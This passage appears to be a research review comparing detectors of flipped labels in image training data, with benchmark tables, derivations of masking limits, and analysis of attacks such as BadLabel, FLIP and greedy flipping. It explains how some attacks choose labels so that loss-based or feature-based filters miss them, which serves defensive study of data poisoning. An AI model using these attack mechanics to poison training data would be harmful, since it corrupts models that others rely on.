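In May 2026, Fridley and four teammates compared four detectors on MNIST for CleanSight, an undergraduate engineering project at the University of Virginia. They tested k-means, Gaussian mixtures, Mahalanobis distance and Wasserstein distance against four label-flipping attacks. Their program flipped the labels, compressed the images, and used each detector to score how likely each label was to be wrong. In a separate thesis on the project, Ibrahim (2026), one of the teammates, describes the methods as ways to detect outliers and lists Hardshell AI as a sponsor.

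K-means found the most flipped labels overall. Gaussian mixtures had the highest precision, and Mahalanobis distance did best on untargeted flips, where the attacker picks images from random classes. Wasserstein distance didn't come first on any of these measures. The team's thesis abstracts give these rankings without figures, so the differences could be large or trivial.

The first two results may also reflect where the thresholds were set. Suppose an attacker flips 1,200 labels. A k-means detector flags 4,000 images and catches 1,000 of the flips, while a mixture detector flags 900 images and catches 800. The k-means detector catches more flips, but its precision is 25%, compared with 89% for the mixture detector, which might have caught just as many with a lower threshold. The team also measured AUROC, which would help to settle this because it doesn't depend on a single threshold.

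The larger comparisons below report figures, but they use photographs and medical images instead of digits and don't apply any of these four detectors to the images themselves.

### Twenty-five detectors on one network

Pickler and colleagues compared 25 detectors on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with flips chosen at random within each class. Every detector used the same nine-layer network design, and training stopped at the epoch with the best validation accuracy. The table shows the percentage of wrong labels each detector misses when it flags as many images as there are wrong labels. Flagging images at random would miss 80% of the wrong labels at a 20% flip rate and 50% at a 50% flip rate.

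| Detector | CIFAR-10, pair 20% | CIFAR-10, symmetric 20% | CIFAR-10, symmetric 50% | CIFAR-100, pair 20% | CIFAR-100, symmetric 20% | CIFAR-100, symmetric 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-probability margin | 6.1 | 7.2 | 5.7 | 17.7 | 9.5 | 8.8 |
| Mean margin (AUM's score) | 8.3 | 7.1 | 5.6 | 22.2 | 9.0 | 8.1 |
| Mean prediction disagreement | 5.6 | 7.6 | 5.9 | 17.7 | 12.5 | 10.5 |
| Mean-probability cross-entropy | 8.1 | 7.6 | 5.9 | 41.4 | 9.8 | 8.5 |
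| Mean cross-entropy | 15.6 | 7.5 | 6.0 | 47.1 | 9.8 | 8.6 |
| Last-epoch cross-entropy | 13.3 | 9.0 | 8.5 | 49.3 | 12.6 | 9.6 |
| Confident Learning (confusion variant), in-sample | 10.9 | 8.6 | 7.8 | 38.8 | 11.7 | 9.3 |
| Confident Learning (confusion variant), held-out | 33.1 | 9.3 | 9.3 | 63.1 | 13.7 | 10.3 |

When 20% of CIFAR-10 labels are flipped symmetrically, all eight detectors do about equally well, missing between 7.1% and 9.3% of the wrong labels. Under pair flipping at the same rate, they miss between 5.6% and 33.1%. With 10,000 wrong labels among 50,000 images, held-out Confident Learning would miss about 930 symmetric flips but 3,310 pair flips, while the mean-probability margin would miss about 720 symmetric flips and 610 pair flips.

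Most of Confident Learning's poor result on pair flips seems to come from the held-out probabilities it usually uses. With in-sample probabilities, the same rule leaves only 10.9% of the pair flips in the data. Held-out scoring also hurts the logit margin. Under pair flipping on CIFAR-10, switching from in-sample to held-out scoring raises the share of flips left by the last-epoch margin from 11.7% to 29.1%, and the share left by the mean margin from 8.3% to 18.7%. Under symmetric flipping, the same switch raises each share by less than two points.

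Confident Learning's results also depend on the variant. The confusion variant skips the method's class thresholds and flags every image whose predicted class differs from its label. The held-out variant that uses those thresholds leaves 23.1% of the pair flips on CIFAR-10, ten points fewer than the confusion variant. Under 20% symmetric flipping, it leaves 23.8% of the flips, more than twice as many as the confusion variant. A defender who picked a held-out variant from its results on symmetric flips would choose the confusion variant, which is the worst of them on pair flips.

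On CIFAR-100, the biggest difference comes from how a detector measures disagreement between the label and the model's prediction. Under pair flipping, mean cross-entropy leaves 47.1% of the wrong labels undetected, while the mean margin leaves 22.2%. Under symmetric flipping at the same rate, the two differ by less than a percentage point. Averaging over epochs doesn't explain the gap under pair flipping, since the margin from the last epoch alone leaves 29.6% undetected, compared with 49.3% for last-epoch cross-entropy.

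Mean prediction disagreement does as well as anything in the table under pair flipping but falls behind on CIFAR-100 under symmetric flipping. CTRL, which clusters images by their training records, is far less consistent. One version had the best result of all 25 detectors on CIFAR-10 with pair flipping, where it missed 5.3% of the flipped labels. At the same flip rate, it missed 40.9% on CIFAR-100 with symmetric flipping, even though its settings were chosen partly using the true flip rate.

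Pickler and colleagues recommend the mean-probability margin when the kind of error is unknown. In each of the six columns, it is less than one percentage point behind the best detector they tested, though it never comes first. The mean margin is up to 4.5 points behind. Since repeated runs usually differed by only a few tenths of a point, the larger gaps are unlikely to be due to chance.

On CIFAR-10 with pair flips, the mean-probability margin beat Confident Learning even when both flagged the number of images chosen by Confident Learning's own method, pruning by noise rate. The margin missed 1.8% of the wrong labels and pruning missed 7.3%, so the margin's lead doesn't come from making Confident Learning flag a number of images it wasn't designed for.

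### Errors that nobody planted

Pickler and colleagues repeated the comparison on errors from real labelling. CIFAR-10N comes with a milder set of human labels, 9% of them wrong, and a harsher set with 40% wrong. In the checked part of Clothing1M, 38% of the labels are wrong, and in Food-101N, a set of food photographs in 101 classes, 19% are. These are again the percentages of wrong labels left:

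| Detector | CIFAR-10N, 9% | CIFAR-10N, 40% | Clothing1M, 38% | Food-101N, 19% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-probability margin | 23.4 | 12.6 | 28.4 | 35.1 |
| Mean margin (AUM's score) | 23.9 | 13.1 | 29.1 | 37.7 |
| Mean-probability cross-entropy | 25.2 | 15.4 | 31.6 | 33.1 |
| Mean cross-entropy | 26.3 | 17.2 | 32.1 | 36.2 |
| Last-epoch cross-entropy | 33.9 | 15.8 | 32.3 | 43.8 |
| Confident Learning (confusion variant), held-out | 29.5 | 16.9 | 33.1 | 44.5 |
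| Random choice | 91.0 | 59.8 | 61.7 | 81.5 |

Human errors are much harder to find than artificial ones, even in the same images. On CIFAR-10 photographs with 20% pair flips, the mean-probability margin missed 6.1% of the wrong labels. On the less noisy set of human labels, it missed 23.4%. The lower flip rate may explain some of the difference, since flagging fewer images leaves less room for false alarms. But on the noisier set of human labels, it still missed 12.6%, about twice the share it missed under 50% symmetric flipping.

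The mean-probability margin beats every other detector on CIFAR-10N and Clothing1M, but mean-probability cross-entropy beats it by two points on Food-101N. Pickler and colleagues say they can't explain this without knowing what kinds of errors Food-101N contains. A defender with a new dataset wouldn't know its kinds of errors either, and so couldn't predict which of the two detectors would do better.

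Held-out scoring looks better on the milder CIFAR-10N labels than it did under pair flipping. It cut the share left by in-sample Confident Learning from 38.0% to 29.5%, and by the last-epoch margin from 33.4% to 29.9%. It didn't help the mean margin, which was already ahead of both.

All these networks stopped training before they had memorised many wrong labels, which probably helped in-sample scoring. Memorisation went further on some of the benchmark's seven tabular datasets. On measurements of human activity with 20% symmetric flips, last-epoch cross-entropy left 33.9% of the wrong labels in place, while mean cross-entropy left 5.5%. The higher figure was mainly due to timing, since cross-entropy left only 3.9% when Pickler and colleagues used checked labels for 10% of the training set to choose a better epoch.

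In a 2024 benchmark by George and colleagues, a detector's success on random errors didn't predict its success on realistic ones, which fits the gap between artificial and human errors. They describe the benchmark as the first comparison to give every detector the same features and underlying classifier for each task.

That benchmark is less useful for choosing an image detector, because George and colleagues worked with text and tables. They also excluded data-poisoning attacks. They warn that detectors that probe a trained model can fail when the model can't pick out the regular patterns in the data, for example because too many labels are wrong.

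### Signed entropy

*On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* introduced a new detector in 2026 and compared it with ten others, mostly on medical images. The detector adds up a network's uncertainty over training, with a sign that depends on whether its prediction matches the label:

$$\text{SEI}_i = \sum_{t=1}^{E} s_i^{[t]}\, H\big(\hat p_i^{[t]}\big), \qquad H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k.$$

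Here $s_i^{[t]}$ is 1 if the most probable class in epoch $t$ is the assigned one and −1 otherwise. The entropy $H$ is highest when the network spreads its probability evenly over the classes. The total is called the *signed entropy integral* (SEI), and a low SEI suggests a wrong label.

As a result, the score depends largely on the epochs in which the network's predictions are still uncertain. If the network gives an image labelled "9" a probability of 0.6 for "4" and 0.4 for "9", the epoch adds −0.67 to the total. If it gives "4" a probability of 0.99, the epoch adds only −0.06, although the evidence against the label is stronger.

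SEI sets its threshold using AUM's trick of relabelling some images as a class that doesn't exist. It flags every image that scores below the average of these fake-class images. If real wrong labels scored like the fake ones, SEI would miss about half of them. But its best reported F1, 83.9%, is possible only if recall is at least 72%, so in that test at least 72% of the real wrong labels must have scored below the fake-class average.

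The main tests used symmetric flipping and a "confusion-calibrated" pattern, in which the chance of each wrong class depends on how often a trained network makes that mistake. If $T_{ab}$ is the entry for class $a$ mistaken as $b$ in the network's confusion table, then

$$P(a \to b) = \eta\, \frac{e^{T_{ab}}}{\sum_{k \neq a} e^{T_{ak}}},$$

where $\eta$ is the flip rate. The definition doesn't give the scale of $T$, which matters a great deal. If the entries are shares between 0 and 1, no wrong class can be more than about 2.7 times as likely as another, and the pattern is close to symmetric flipping. If they are counts, ten extra confusions make a class about 22,000 times as likely, and nearly every error in a class goes to the same wrong label.

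The table shows F1 scores, in percent, on ISIC, a set of about 10,000 photographs of skin lesions in seven classes. The last row is the score for flagging every image, which depends only on the flip rate.

| Detector | Symmetric, 10% | Symmetric, 50% | Confusion, 10% | Confusion, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEI with CLIP | 50.4 | 83.9 | 47.8 | 79.9 |
| AUM | 48.7 | 81.7 | 43.0 | 71.4 |
| CORES, which filters by training loss | 36.2 | 82.7 | 35.8 | 42.9 |
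| LEMoN, which compares images and captions with their neighbours | 38.4 | 75.4 | 30.6 | 67.1 |
| SimiFeat | 32.0 | 41.6 | 38.5 | 46.2 |
| Confident Learning | 34.2 | 43.6 | 38.1 | 43.3 |
| DeFT, which adapts CLIP's text prompts | 25.7 | 55.4 | 15.3 | 34.4 |
| Flag everything | 18.2 | 66.7 | 18.2 | 66.7 |

At a flip rate of 50%, SimiFeat, Confident Learning and DeFT all do worse than flagging every image. This may be due more to their usual cut-offs than to poor ability to tell right labels from wrong ones, since Confident Learning also flagged too few images in ALED's tests.

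SEI came first in all 30 tests with artificially flipped labels, which used images of skin lesions, retinas and prostate tissue, and on two datasets with naturally occurring errors. But its designers ran the comparison, and new methods often come first in every test their designers run, so an independent test would be more convincing. On the skin lesions with symmetric flips, SEI led AUM by only two or three points.

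Some of SEI's lead may also come from CLIP, which was pretrained on a huge number of other images. With an ordinary ResNet-50 in place of CLIP, SEI's F1 on skin lesions at 20% confusion noise was 57.6%, barely above AUM's 57.2%, and at 30% AUM was slightly ahead. SEI stayed well ahead at 40% and 50%. The paper attributes the results more to SEI's score than to CLIP, which fits the results on tissue images better than those on skin lesions at 20% and 30% noise.

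### Vision-language models

A model such as CLIP can detect mislabeled images without training on the suspect labels. It scores how well an image matches each class name, and a defender can flag every image that scores higher for another class than for its assigned one.

In *MISF*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried this with BLIP, another vision-language model, on RESISC45, which has satellite and aerial scenes in 45 classes, and on photographs of 37 pet breeds. They also tested their own detector, MISF. It starts with a small set of images known to be correctly labelled and adds 500 synthetic ones per class, which an image generator makes from prompts written by ChatGPT. It trains a ResNet-50 on these, accepts the images whose labels match the network's confident predictions, retrains, and repeats. It flags any images it hasn't accepted by the end.

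For RESISC45, the table gives recall followed by the share of correct labels wrongly flagged, both in percent. "Asymmetric" flipping, like pair flipping, assigns some wrong classes more often than others.

| Detector | Symmetric, 20% | Asymmetric, 20% | Symmetric, 40% | Asymmetric, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident Learning | 60.3 / 61.8 | 76.9 / 76.3 | 78.2 / 78.5 | 66.8 / 67.8 |
| SimiFeat | 98.9 / 28.2 | 94.0 / 27.6 | 98.0 / 40.5 | 58.5 / 34.3 |
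| Cola, which grows a clean subset | 96.1 / 1.2 | 90.2 / 1.7 | 96.1 / 1.4 | 54.8 / 3.5 |
| BLIP | 98.9 / 50.1 | 94.8 / 50.0 | 99.1 / 50.2 | 94.4 / 50.0 |
| MISF | 99.2 / 7.1 | 98.1 / 6.6 | 99.7 / 4.0 | 98.4 / 4.5 |

BLIP catches nearly all the wrong labels, but it also flags half of the correct ones. This kind of detector flags a correct label whenever the model misclassifies the image, so its performance is limited by how well the model classifies the images. Oddly, BLIP misclassified almost exactly half of the images in both datasets, even though satellite scenes and pets have little in common.

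In this experiment, Confident Learning flags correct and wrong labels at nearly the same rate, so it does no better than random choice. It found about 90% of symmetric flips on CIFAR-10 in the benchmark by Pickler and colleagues, so something specific to this experiment probably went wrong, such as the training of the network it relies on. Several of the averages printed with these results also don't match the individual figures.

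Chen and colleagues conclude that MISF beats the existing detectors, and it has the highest recall in every column of their table. At a flip rate of 20%, however, Cola makes far fewer false alarms. Under symmetric flipping at that rate, Cola's recall and false-alarm rate imply a precision of 95% and an F1 of 0.96, against 78% and 0.87 for MISF. A defender who had to recheck every flagged image by hand would probably prefer Cola in that case. Under 40% asymmetric flipping, MISF is better, with an F1 of 0.96 against 0.68. The comparison also favors MISF over Confident Learning and SimiFeat because those two detectors receive no clean or synthetic images.

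### When more labels are wrong

The effect of a higher flip rate on detectors depends on the pattern of the flips. On the satellite scenes, the pattern made little difference to the recall of SimiFeat or Cola at a 20% flip rate. Raising the rate to 40% hardly changed their recall under symmetric flipping, but under asymmetric flipping it cut SimiFeat's recall from 94.0% to 58.5% and Cola's from 90.2% to 54.8%.

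CORES shows a similar split on the skin lesions. With 10% symmetric flips it ranked seventh of the eleven detectors, and with 50% it ranked second, ahead of AUM. With confusion-based errors it also started seventh and rose to third at 20% and 30%, but dropped to tenth at 50%.

In Pickler and colleagues' experiments, the detectors' ranking changed less as the flip rate rose, but above 20% they tested only symmetric flips. On CIFAR-100, mean-probability cross-entropy was slightly behind the mean-probability margin at 20% and slightly ahead at 50%. The changes were bigger for CTRL. On CIFAR-10, the share of wrong labels left by its margin version fell from 18.8% to 6.8%, while the share left by its cross-entropy version rose from 8.2% to 11.9%.

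On CIFAR-10, the mean-probability margin left 7.2% of the wrong labels in place at a flip rate of 20% and 5.7% at 50%. The lower percentage doesn't mean that the task got easier. Out of 50,000 images, about 720 still have wrong labels at the 20% flip rate and about 1,430 at 50%, even though the defender rechecks two and a half times as many images at 50%.

That benchmark does not include pair flipping above 20%. AUM's recall on concentrated flips fell as the flip rate rose in its designers' experiments, so the good results for margins at 20% may not hold at higher rates.

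### Where the studies agree

AUM beats Confident Learning in every image test that includes both. In the benchmark by Pickler and colleagues, AUM's mean margin left fewer wrong labels than any of the eight versions of Confident Learning on all ten combinations of images and errors. In *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images*, AUM had a higher F1 than Confident Learning in all 32 tests. The choice of thresholds may explain part of the second result, but not the first, because every detector in that benchmark flagged the same number of images. Neither study proposed AUM or Confident Learning, so their agreement is more persuasive than either study's favorable results for its own detector.

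Across the studies, scores from a whole training run also usually beat those from a single epoch. Averaging the logit margin over training helped on all ten of those combinations. On the skin lesions with 20% confusion-based errors, signed entropy gave an F1 of 59.4% when summed over training, compared with 44.6% from the last epoch alone. Averaging is less reliable for cross-entropy. It made detection worse on CIFAR-10's pair flips and on the noisier CIFAR-10N labels, probably because a few epochs with very high losses can dominate an image's average.

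Structured errors can make detection harder or easier, depending on the detector and the dataset. Pickler and colleagues found that pair flips were much harder to detect than symmetric ones for cross-entropy and held-out Confident Learning, but slightly easier for the mean-probability margin on CIFAR-10. On the skin lesions at a flip rate of 20%, SimiFeat and Confident Learning both scored higher under confusion-based errors than under symmetric flipping, but both scored lower on the retina photographs.

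Whether it is better to track a network during training or use an existing model depends on the images. On CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays with naturally occurring label errors, AUM, which tracks training, had an F1 of 80.3%, ahead of LEMoN at 79.4%, DeFT at 71.7% and SimiFeat at 70.3%. On CIFAR-100N, which has human labeling errors in everyday photographs, SimiFeat reached 79.2%, ahead of LEMoN at 78.4%, DeFT at 75.0% and AUM at 74.5%. SimiFeat, LEMoN and DeFT all use models trained on other images, which resemble everyday photographs much more than they resemble X-rays.

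## Why does the kind of attack change which detector works?

Every detector measures some sign of a wrong label, such as an unusual distance from the rest of the class, a high loss, or neighbours with other labels. An attack can weaken one of these signs and leave the others intact. How well a detector works depends largely on whether the flipped images come from one class or many, how many classes are plausible for each image, how the attacker picks the images, and whether the detector's features have adapted to the wrong labels.

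### Flips from one class or from many

Suppose 20% of the MNIST images labelled "9" are really 4s. A detector that measures each image's Mahalanobis distance from its assigned class estimates the average and covariance of that class from all the images labelled "9", including the 4s. The further the 4s lie from the 9s, the more they increase the estimated spread in that direction. The formula divides by that spread, which limits how distant the 4s appear.

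This limits how unusual the 4s can look. Let $a$ be the share of intruders in the class, and take any direction in feature space. If the centres of the two groups are $D$ apart in that direction, the average of the whole class lies $(1-a)D$ from the intruders' centre. The variance of the class is at least $a(1-a)D^2$, because the gap between the two centres contributes that much before any spread within the groups. The squared distance divided by the variance is therefore at most

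$$\frac{(1-a)^2D^2}{a(1-a)D^2} = \frac{1-a}{a}.$$

The squared Mahalanobis distance is the largest value of this ratio over all directions, so it has the same limit. When 20% of the images are mislabeled, the limit is 4, no matter how different the digits 4 and 9 look.

The exact value depends on how well the features separate the two digits. If both have the same spread, and $q$ is the squared Mahalanobis distance between their centres using only that spread, then

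$$M^2 = \frac{(1-a)^2\,q}{1 + a(1-a)\,q}.$$

When the centres are four standard deviations apart, $q$ is 16 and $M^2$ is 2.9, which is already most of the way to the limit, so better features could add very little.

Now suppose the attacker fills the same 20% of the class with images of all nine other digits. Each of these digits makes up only 2.2% of the class, so the limit for its centre is 0.978/0.022, or about 44. The mislabeled images lie in nine different directions and widen the class only slightly in each.

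Whether an extra 4 or 44 stands out depends on how much the squared distance varies among ordinary images. *Notes on the Theory of Statistical Symbol Recognition* (2026) shows that the expected squared Mahalanobis distance within a class equals the number of dimensions. With 50 features the average is 50, and for a bell-shaped class the standard deviation is $\sqrt{2 \times 50} = 10$, so an extra 4 is hard to see but an extra 44 is obvious.

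The table shows what the formulas imply for whole groups of images. It assumes that every digit has the same bell-shaped spread and that the directions from the 9s to the nine intruding digits are at right angles to one another. The AUROC values are approximate.

| Source of the 20% | Separation from the 9s | Average squared distance, intruders | Average squared distance, true 9s | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
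| One digit | 4 standard deviations | 52.2 | 49.5 | 0.58 |
| Nine digits | 4 standard deviations | 59.1 | 47.7 | 0.78 |
| One digit | Very large | 53.0 | 49.3 | 0.61 |
| Nine digits | Very large | 85.0 | 41.3 | Almost 1 |

Statisticians call this problem *masking*. *High-Breakdown Robust Multivariate Methods* (2008) describes how a group of outliers can shift the average and covariance so much that the outliers' own distances become small. *Minimum Covariance Determinant and Extensions* (2017) gives an example with wine measurements, where the ordinary distances flagged three mild outliers and a robust version flagged eight. *ICS for Multivariate Outlier Detection with Application to Quality Control* (2016) studies masking with a model much like the one above, in which the outliers form several compact clusters beside a majority group.

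A defender can avoid the limit by estimating the centre and spread from the most compact part of the class, as ALED does. It also helps to compare an image's distances to both classes. If the attacker has only relabelled 4s as 9s, nearly all the images still labelled "4" really are 4s. A relabelled 4 is much closer to that class than a true 9 is, so the difference between an image's distances to "4" and "9" separates them even when the distance to "9" alone does not.

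The limit is a likely reason why Mahalanobis distance did best on untargeted flips in the CleanSight project. This is a conjecture, since it assumes the students measured only the distance to the assigned class and estimated the covariance from the suspect labels. Another feature of their attacks could have produced the result.

K-means, which found the most flips overall in that project, benefits when the flips are concentrated. With two centres per class, it looks for the split that most reduces the average squared distance between an image and its centre. Separating the 4s from the 9s reduces this average by $a(1-a)D^2$, or $0.16D^2$. The main alternative is to split the class through the middle along its widest direction, for example by separating upright digits from slanted ones. For a bell-shaped class with standard deviation $\sigma$ in that direction, this reduces the average by about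 $0.64\sigma^2$. K-means should therefore separate out the 4s once $D$ exceeds about $2\sigma$.

If the 20% comes from nine digits, separating any one of them gains only $0.022D^2$, so $D$ has to exceed about $5.4\sigma$. Putting all nine in one cluster is no better, because they lie in different directions and their common centre is much closer to the 9s. Taking the flips from one digit instead of nine therefore makes them harder to find by Mahalanobis distance and easier to find by clustering.

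### When two classes are plausible

Detectors that use a classifier's predictions are also sensitive to concentration, but for a different reason. Suppose a network gives a 4 relabelled as "9" a probability of 0.50 for "4" and 0.45 for "9". Its cross-entropy is 0.80. The smudged but correctly labelled 9 described earlier has a higher cross-entropy, 1.20, because its label had a probability of only 0.30. Ranking by cross-entropy therefore makes the smudged 9 look more suspicious than the relabelled 4. Ranking by margin gives the correct order, since the margin is 0.11 for the relabelled 4 and −1.35 for the smudged 9.

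Pair flipping produces many such cases and symmetric flipping very few. With 20% symmetric flipping, a network that has learned how common each label is for each digit but hasn't memorised individual images gives a flipped image's label a probability of 0.022, for a loss of 3.8. With 20% pair flipping, the probability is 0.20 and the loss is only 1.6.

A correctly labelled image can also have a high loss even if the network classifies it correctly. With $c$ classes, the most probable class has a probability of at least $1/c$, so the loss is at most $\ln c$, which is 2.3 for ten classes and 4.6 for 100. For cross-entropy to rank every typical flip above all such images, the flip's loss has to exceed that value:

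$$\text{symmetric: } \ln\frac{c-1}{\epsilon} > \ln c \;\Longleftrightarrow\; \epsilon < \frac{c-1}{c}, \qquad \text{pair: } \ln\frac{1}{\epsilon} > \ln c \;\Longleftrightarrow\; \epsilon < \frac{1}{c}.$$

This holds for symmetric flipping up to the flip rate at which the correct label stops being the most common, but for pair flipping it holds only below 10% with ten classes and below 1% with 100. The margin still works for pair flipping at higher rates, because it is negative for every image whose label is the network's first choice and stays positive for typical pair flips until the flip rate reaches 50%.

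This would explain why cross-entropy and the margin performed almost equally well under symmetric flipping in the benchmark by Pickler and colleagues, but very differently under pair flipping, especially on CIFAR-100. They apply the same reasoning to human errors, since a person is likely to confuse an image with only a few related classes. They infer this from the detectors' results and don't test it separately.

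The margin has no such advantage once the network has memorised the flips, because the assigned class then has the highest probability for wrong labels too. Dey and Islam scored FLIP's wrong labels with the network that had trained on them. Cross-entropy and the margin had AUROCs of 0.757 and 0.766 in the dog-to-cat attack, and 0.893 and 0.891 in the truck-to-deer attack. These flips were heavily concentrated, so concentration alone doesn't make the margin the better choice. The network must also still give the true class the highest probability.

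### Effective flips and ordinary-looking ones

An attacker who picks the most damaging images may also make them easier to find. Suppose a linear classifier separates 1s from 7s, and its scores average 2 for the 7s and −2 for the 1s, with a standard deviation of 1 for each digit. The attacker relabels a fifth of the 7s as "1". A relabeled 7 with score $s$ has a hinge loss of $1+s$, and its score is $s+2$ away from the average score of the 1s.

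| Which 7s the attacker relabels | Average loss under the label "1" | Average distance from the 1s |
|---|---|---|
| The most ambiguous fifth | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| A random fifth | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| The clearest fifth | 4.4 | 5.4 |

Flipping the labels of the clearest 7s affects the classifier most, but these images are also the furthest from their new class. An outlier detector should therefore find them more easily than 7s flipped at random, and should find ambiguous 7s least easily.

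Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2018), the Imperial College group behind the greedy flipping attack, measured this trade-off in a separate paper, *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection*. They compared three attacks on linear classifiers. The random attacker flips labels chosen at random. The informed attacker trains a classifier on the clean data and flips the labels that, once flipped, give it the largest squared error. The "optimal" attacker adds new training examples and adjusts their features step by step to do as much harm as possible.

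For each class, their filter draws 20 examples at random from a trusted set and scores a new example by its distance to the nearest one. It rejects any example that scores higher than 99% of the trusted examples. Because the flipped labels don't affect this threshold, the filter avoids masking.

The table shows the classifier's test error when the attack affects 20% of the training data. The digits are MNIST's 1s and 7s, and the emails are spam and ordinary messages.

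| Data and attack | No attack | Attack, no filter | Attack, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, optimal | 3.7% | 39.1% | 7.0% |
| Emails, optimal | 11.2% | 19.5% | 11.6% |
| Emails, random flips | 11.2% | 18.0% | 14.9% |

On the emails, the filter removed about 95% of the error added by the optimal attack, but less than half of the error added by random flips. The random flips therefore did more harm than the optimal attack once the filter was in place. Paudice and colleagues suggest a trade-off between how effective an attack is and how hard it is to detect, and say researchers should account for it when modeling poisoning attacks.

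Their results on informed flips only partly support this. The filter worked well against them on the digits but had little effect on the emails, even though an informed attacker deliberately picks examples far from their new class. How much a flip stands out evidently depends on the data as well as the attacker's rule. Which filter worked best also depended on the data. A method based on local density was among the best on the emails and the worst on the digits, probably because density is hard to estimate from 784 pixels.

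The experiment measured the classifier's error, not how many wrong labels the filter caught, so it gives only indirect evidence about detection. The trusted set was also as large as the training set, with 800 digits or 200 emails in each, so a defender could have trained on it directly.

### BadLabel

An effective attack can also be hard to detect with a detector that learns from the suspect labels. BadLabel, the attack by Zhang and colleagues, changes labels to ones that a well-trained network would give very low probability, but a network trained on the changed labels soon gives them higher probability than the correct ones.

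The attacker trains a network on the correct labels and keeps a running score for every image and class. After each epoch, each score rises or falls with the logarithm of the probability that the network gives that class for that image, so a class that repeatedly gets a very low probability ends up with the lowest score. The attacker then picks the images with the lowest minimum scores and relabels each one as its lowest-scoring class.

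On MNIST this might relabel a clear 4 as "0", a mistake few annotators would make. Similar images tend to have the same least plausible class, so the flips form clusters far from the class boundaries. Within such a cluster, wrong labels can outnumber right ones, as with the open-topped 4s, and the network then learns the wrong label as a common pattern.

Zhang and colleagues observed this on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels flipped. After five epochs, the wrong labels tended to have lower losses than the correct ones, and with further training the two groups' losses became almost indistinguishable. A detector that flags high losses would have flagged correct labels early on and done little better than chance later.

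They tested training methods that rely on the same signal, but didn't measure any detector's recall. Co-teaching trains on the images with the lowest losses. DivideMix fits a two-part mixture to the losses and discards the labels of the high-loss group. The table gives the best test accuracy each method reached with 40% of the labels wrong.

| Training method | MNIST, symmetric | MNIST, BadLabel | CIFAR-10, symmetric | CIFAR-10, BadLabel |
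|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 97.5% | 74.4% | 79.9% | 58.8% |
| Co-teaching | 99.0% | 67.4% | 84.8% | 56.8% |
| DivideMix | 99.4% | 64.8% | 95.1% | 58.4% |

Both methods do better than ordinary training under symmetric flipping but worse under BadLabel. Choosing low-loss images helps if most of them are correctly labeled and does harm if the attacker mislabeled many of them. At a 60% flip rate on CIFAR-10, ordinary training reached 39.6% accuracy under BadLabel, while DivideMix reached only 28.4%.

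Defence is easier when fewer labels are flipped. ProMix, another method for training on unreliable labels, reached 99.7% accuracy on MNIST with 20% of labels flipped, but only 69.4% with 40% flipped.

BadLabel may be much less of a problem for a detector that never learns from the suspect labels. The attacker chooses labels to which a network trained on correct data assigns low probability, so such a network would give them very high losses. Zhang and colleagues describe the network used for their main loss plot as properly trained, but according to their appendix it was DivideMix after ten epochs on data with 40% wrong labels. The overlap in that plot therefore reflects losses from a network that had already learned from BadLabel's labels. Comparing frozen features could give very different results, though a dense cluster of flipped labels might still make a neighbour vote wrong.

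Their own countermeasure, Robust DivideMix, starts by altering every label slightly in the direction that raises its loss:

$$\tilde Y = Y' + \lambda\,\nabla_{Y'}\,\ell\big(Y', f(X)\big).$$

Here $Y'$ is the label written as a 1 for the assigned class and 0 for the others. For cross-entropy, the method adds $-\lambda\log \hat p_j$ to the entry for class $j$, so the least probable class gains most. It then computes losses with ordinary one-class labels. If these come from the largest entry of $\tilde Y$, as seems likely, a label changes only when the assigned class is more than $e^{1/\lambda}$ times as probable as the least probable class, or 3.5 times when $\lambda = 0.8$.

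This step therefore changes the labels that the network already fits well, and their losses become high. Early in training on BadLabel, many of those labels are the flipped ones, so the step partly reverses the usual ranking. The method uses this step once, to pick an initial set of trusted images.

With 40% BadLabel flips on CIFAR-10, Robust DivideMix reached 86.7% accuracy, against 60.2% without its label-altering step. But the best $\lambda$ varied with the attack. With 60% BadLabel flips, 1.0 worked best, while under symmetric flipping, raising $\lambda$ from 0.2 to 1.0 cut average accuracy from 86.5% to 70.1%. This drop would be expected if the step reverses the loss ranking, since a low loss suggests a correct label under symmetric flipping. A defender who doesn't know the attack can't tell which $\lambda$ to use.

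### Features that have learned the wrong labels

A detector can compare images and still depend on the wrong labels, if its features come from a network that trained on them. Dey and Islam isolated this effect by running the same neighbour test on the same FLIP labels and changing only the features. In the dog-to-cat attack, these were the AUROC values:

| Source of the features | Labels it learned from | AUROC |
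|---|---|---|
| ResNet-32 trained on the attacked data | The labels under check, 3% of them flipped | 0.546 |
| Frozen DINOv2 | None | 0.967 |
| ResNet-32 trained on clean data | The correct labels | 0.995 |

The first result is barely better than chance. The third is a control rather than a usable detector, because a defender with correct labels has nothing to check. It rules out the explanation that a small ResNet produces worse features than DINOv2. The two ResNets have the same design and training procedure, and the one trained on correct labels gave the best features of all.

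The network's last layer separates classes with a flat boundary, which helps explain the failure. The network can classify a dog image as "cat" only if the image's features lie on the cat side of that boundary, so training has to move dogs with flipped labels away from the other dogs. Their new neighbours are cats or other flipped dogs, all labelled "cat", so the neighbour test does not flag them. Dey and Islam cite a plot by FLIP's designers in which the flipped images move towards the target class during training.

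That drift suggests that features from an earlier epoch might work better, since the network would have fitted fewer of the flipped labels. Training length may also help explain why ALED did well on two medical datasets, even though its features came from a network trained on the suspect labels. The wrong labels in those datasets were also random, so they had no common pattern for the network to learn.

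The effect was similar for four detectors and two attacks. The table gives AUPRC first for the truck-to-deer attack, then for dog-to-cat. A random ranking would score 0.03.

| Detector | Attacked ResNet | Small DINOv2 | Large DINOv2 | Clean ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour disagreement | 0.26 / 0.05 | 0.61 / 0.35 | 0.74 / 0.52 | 0.97 / 0.86 |
| Neighbour similarity | 0.25 / 0.05 | 0.63 / 0.42 | 0.75 / 0.59 | 0.97 / 0.88 |
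| Class averages | 0.22 / 0.04 | 0.97 / 0.67 | 0.99 / 0.85 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Trimmed class averages | 0.27 / 0.04 | 0.98 / 0.73 | 0.99 / 0.87 | 1.00 / 1.00 |

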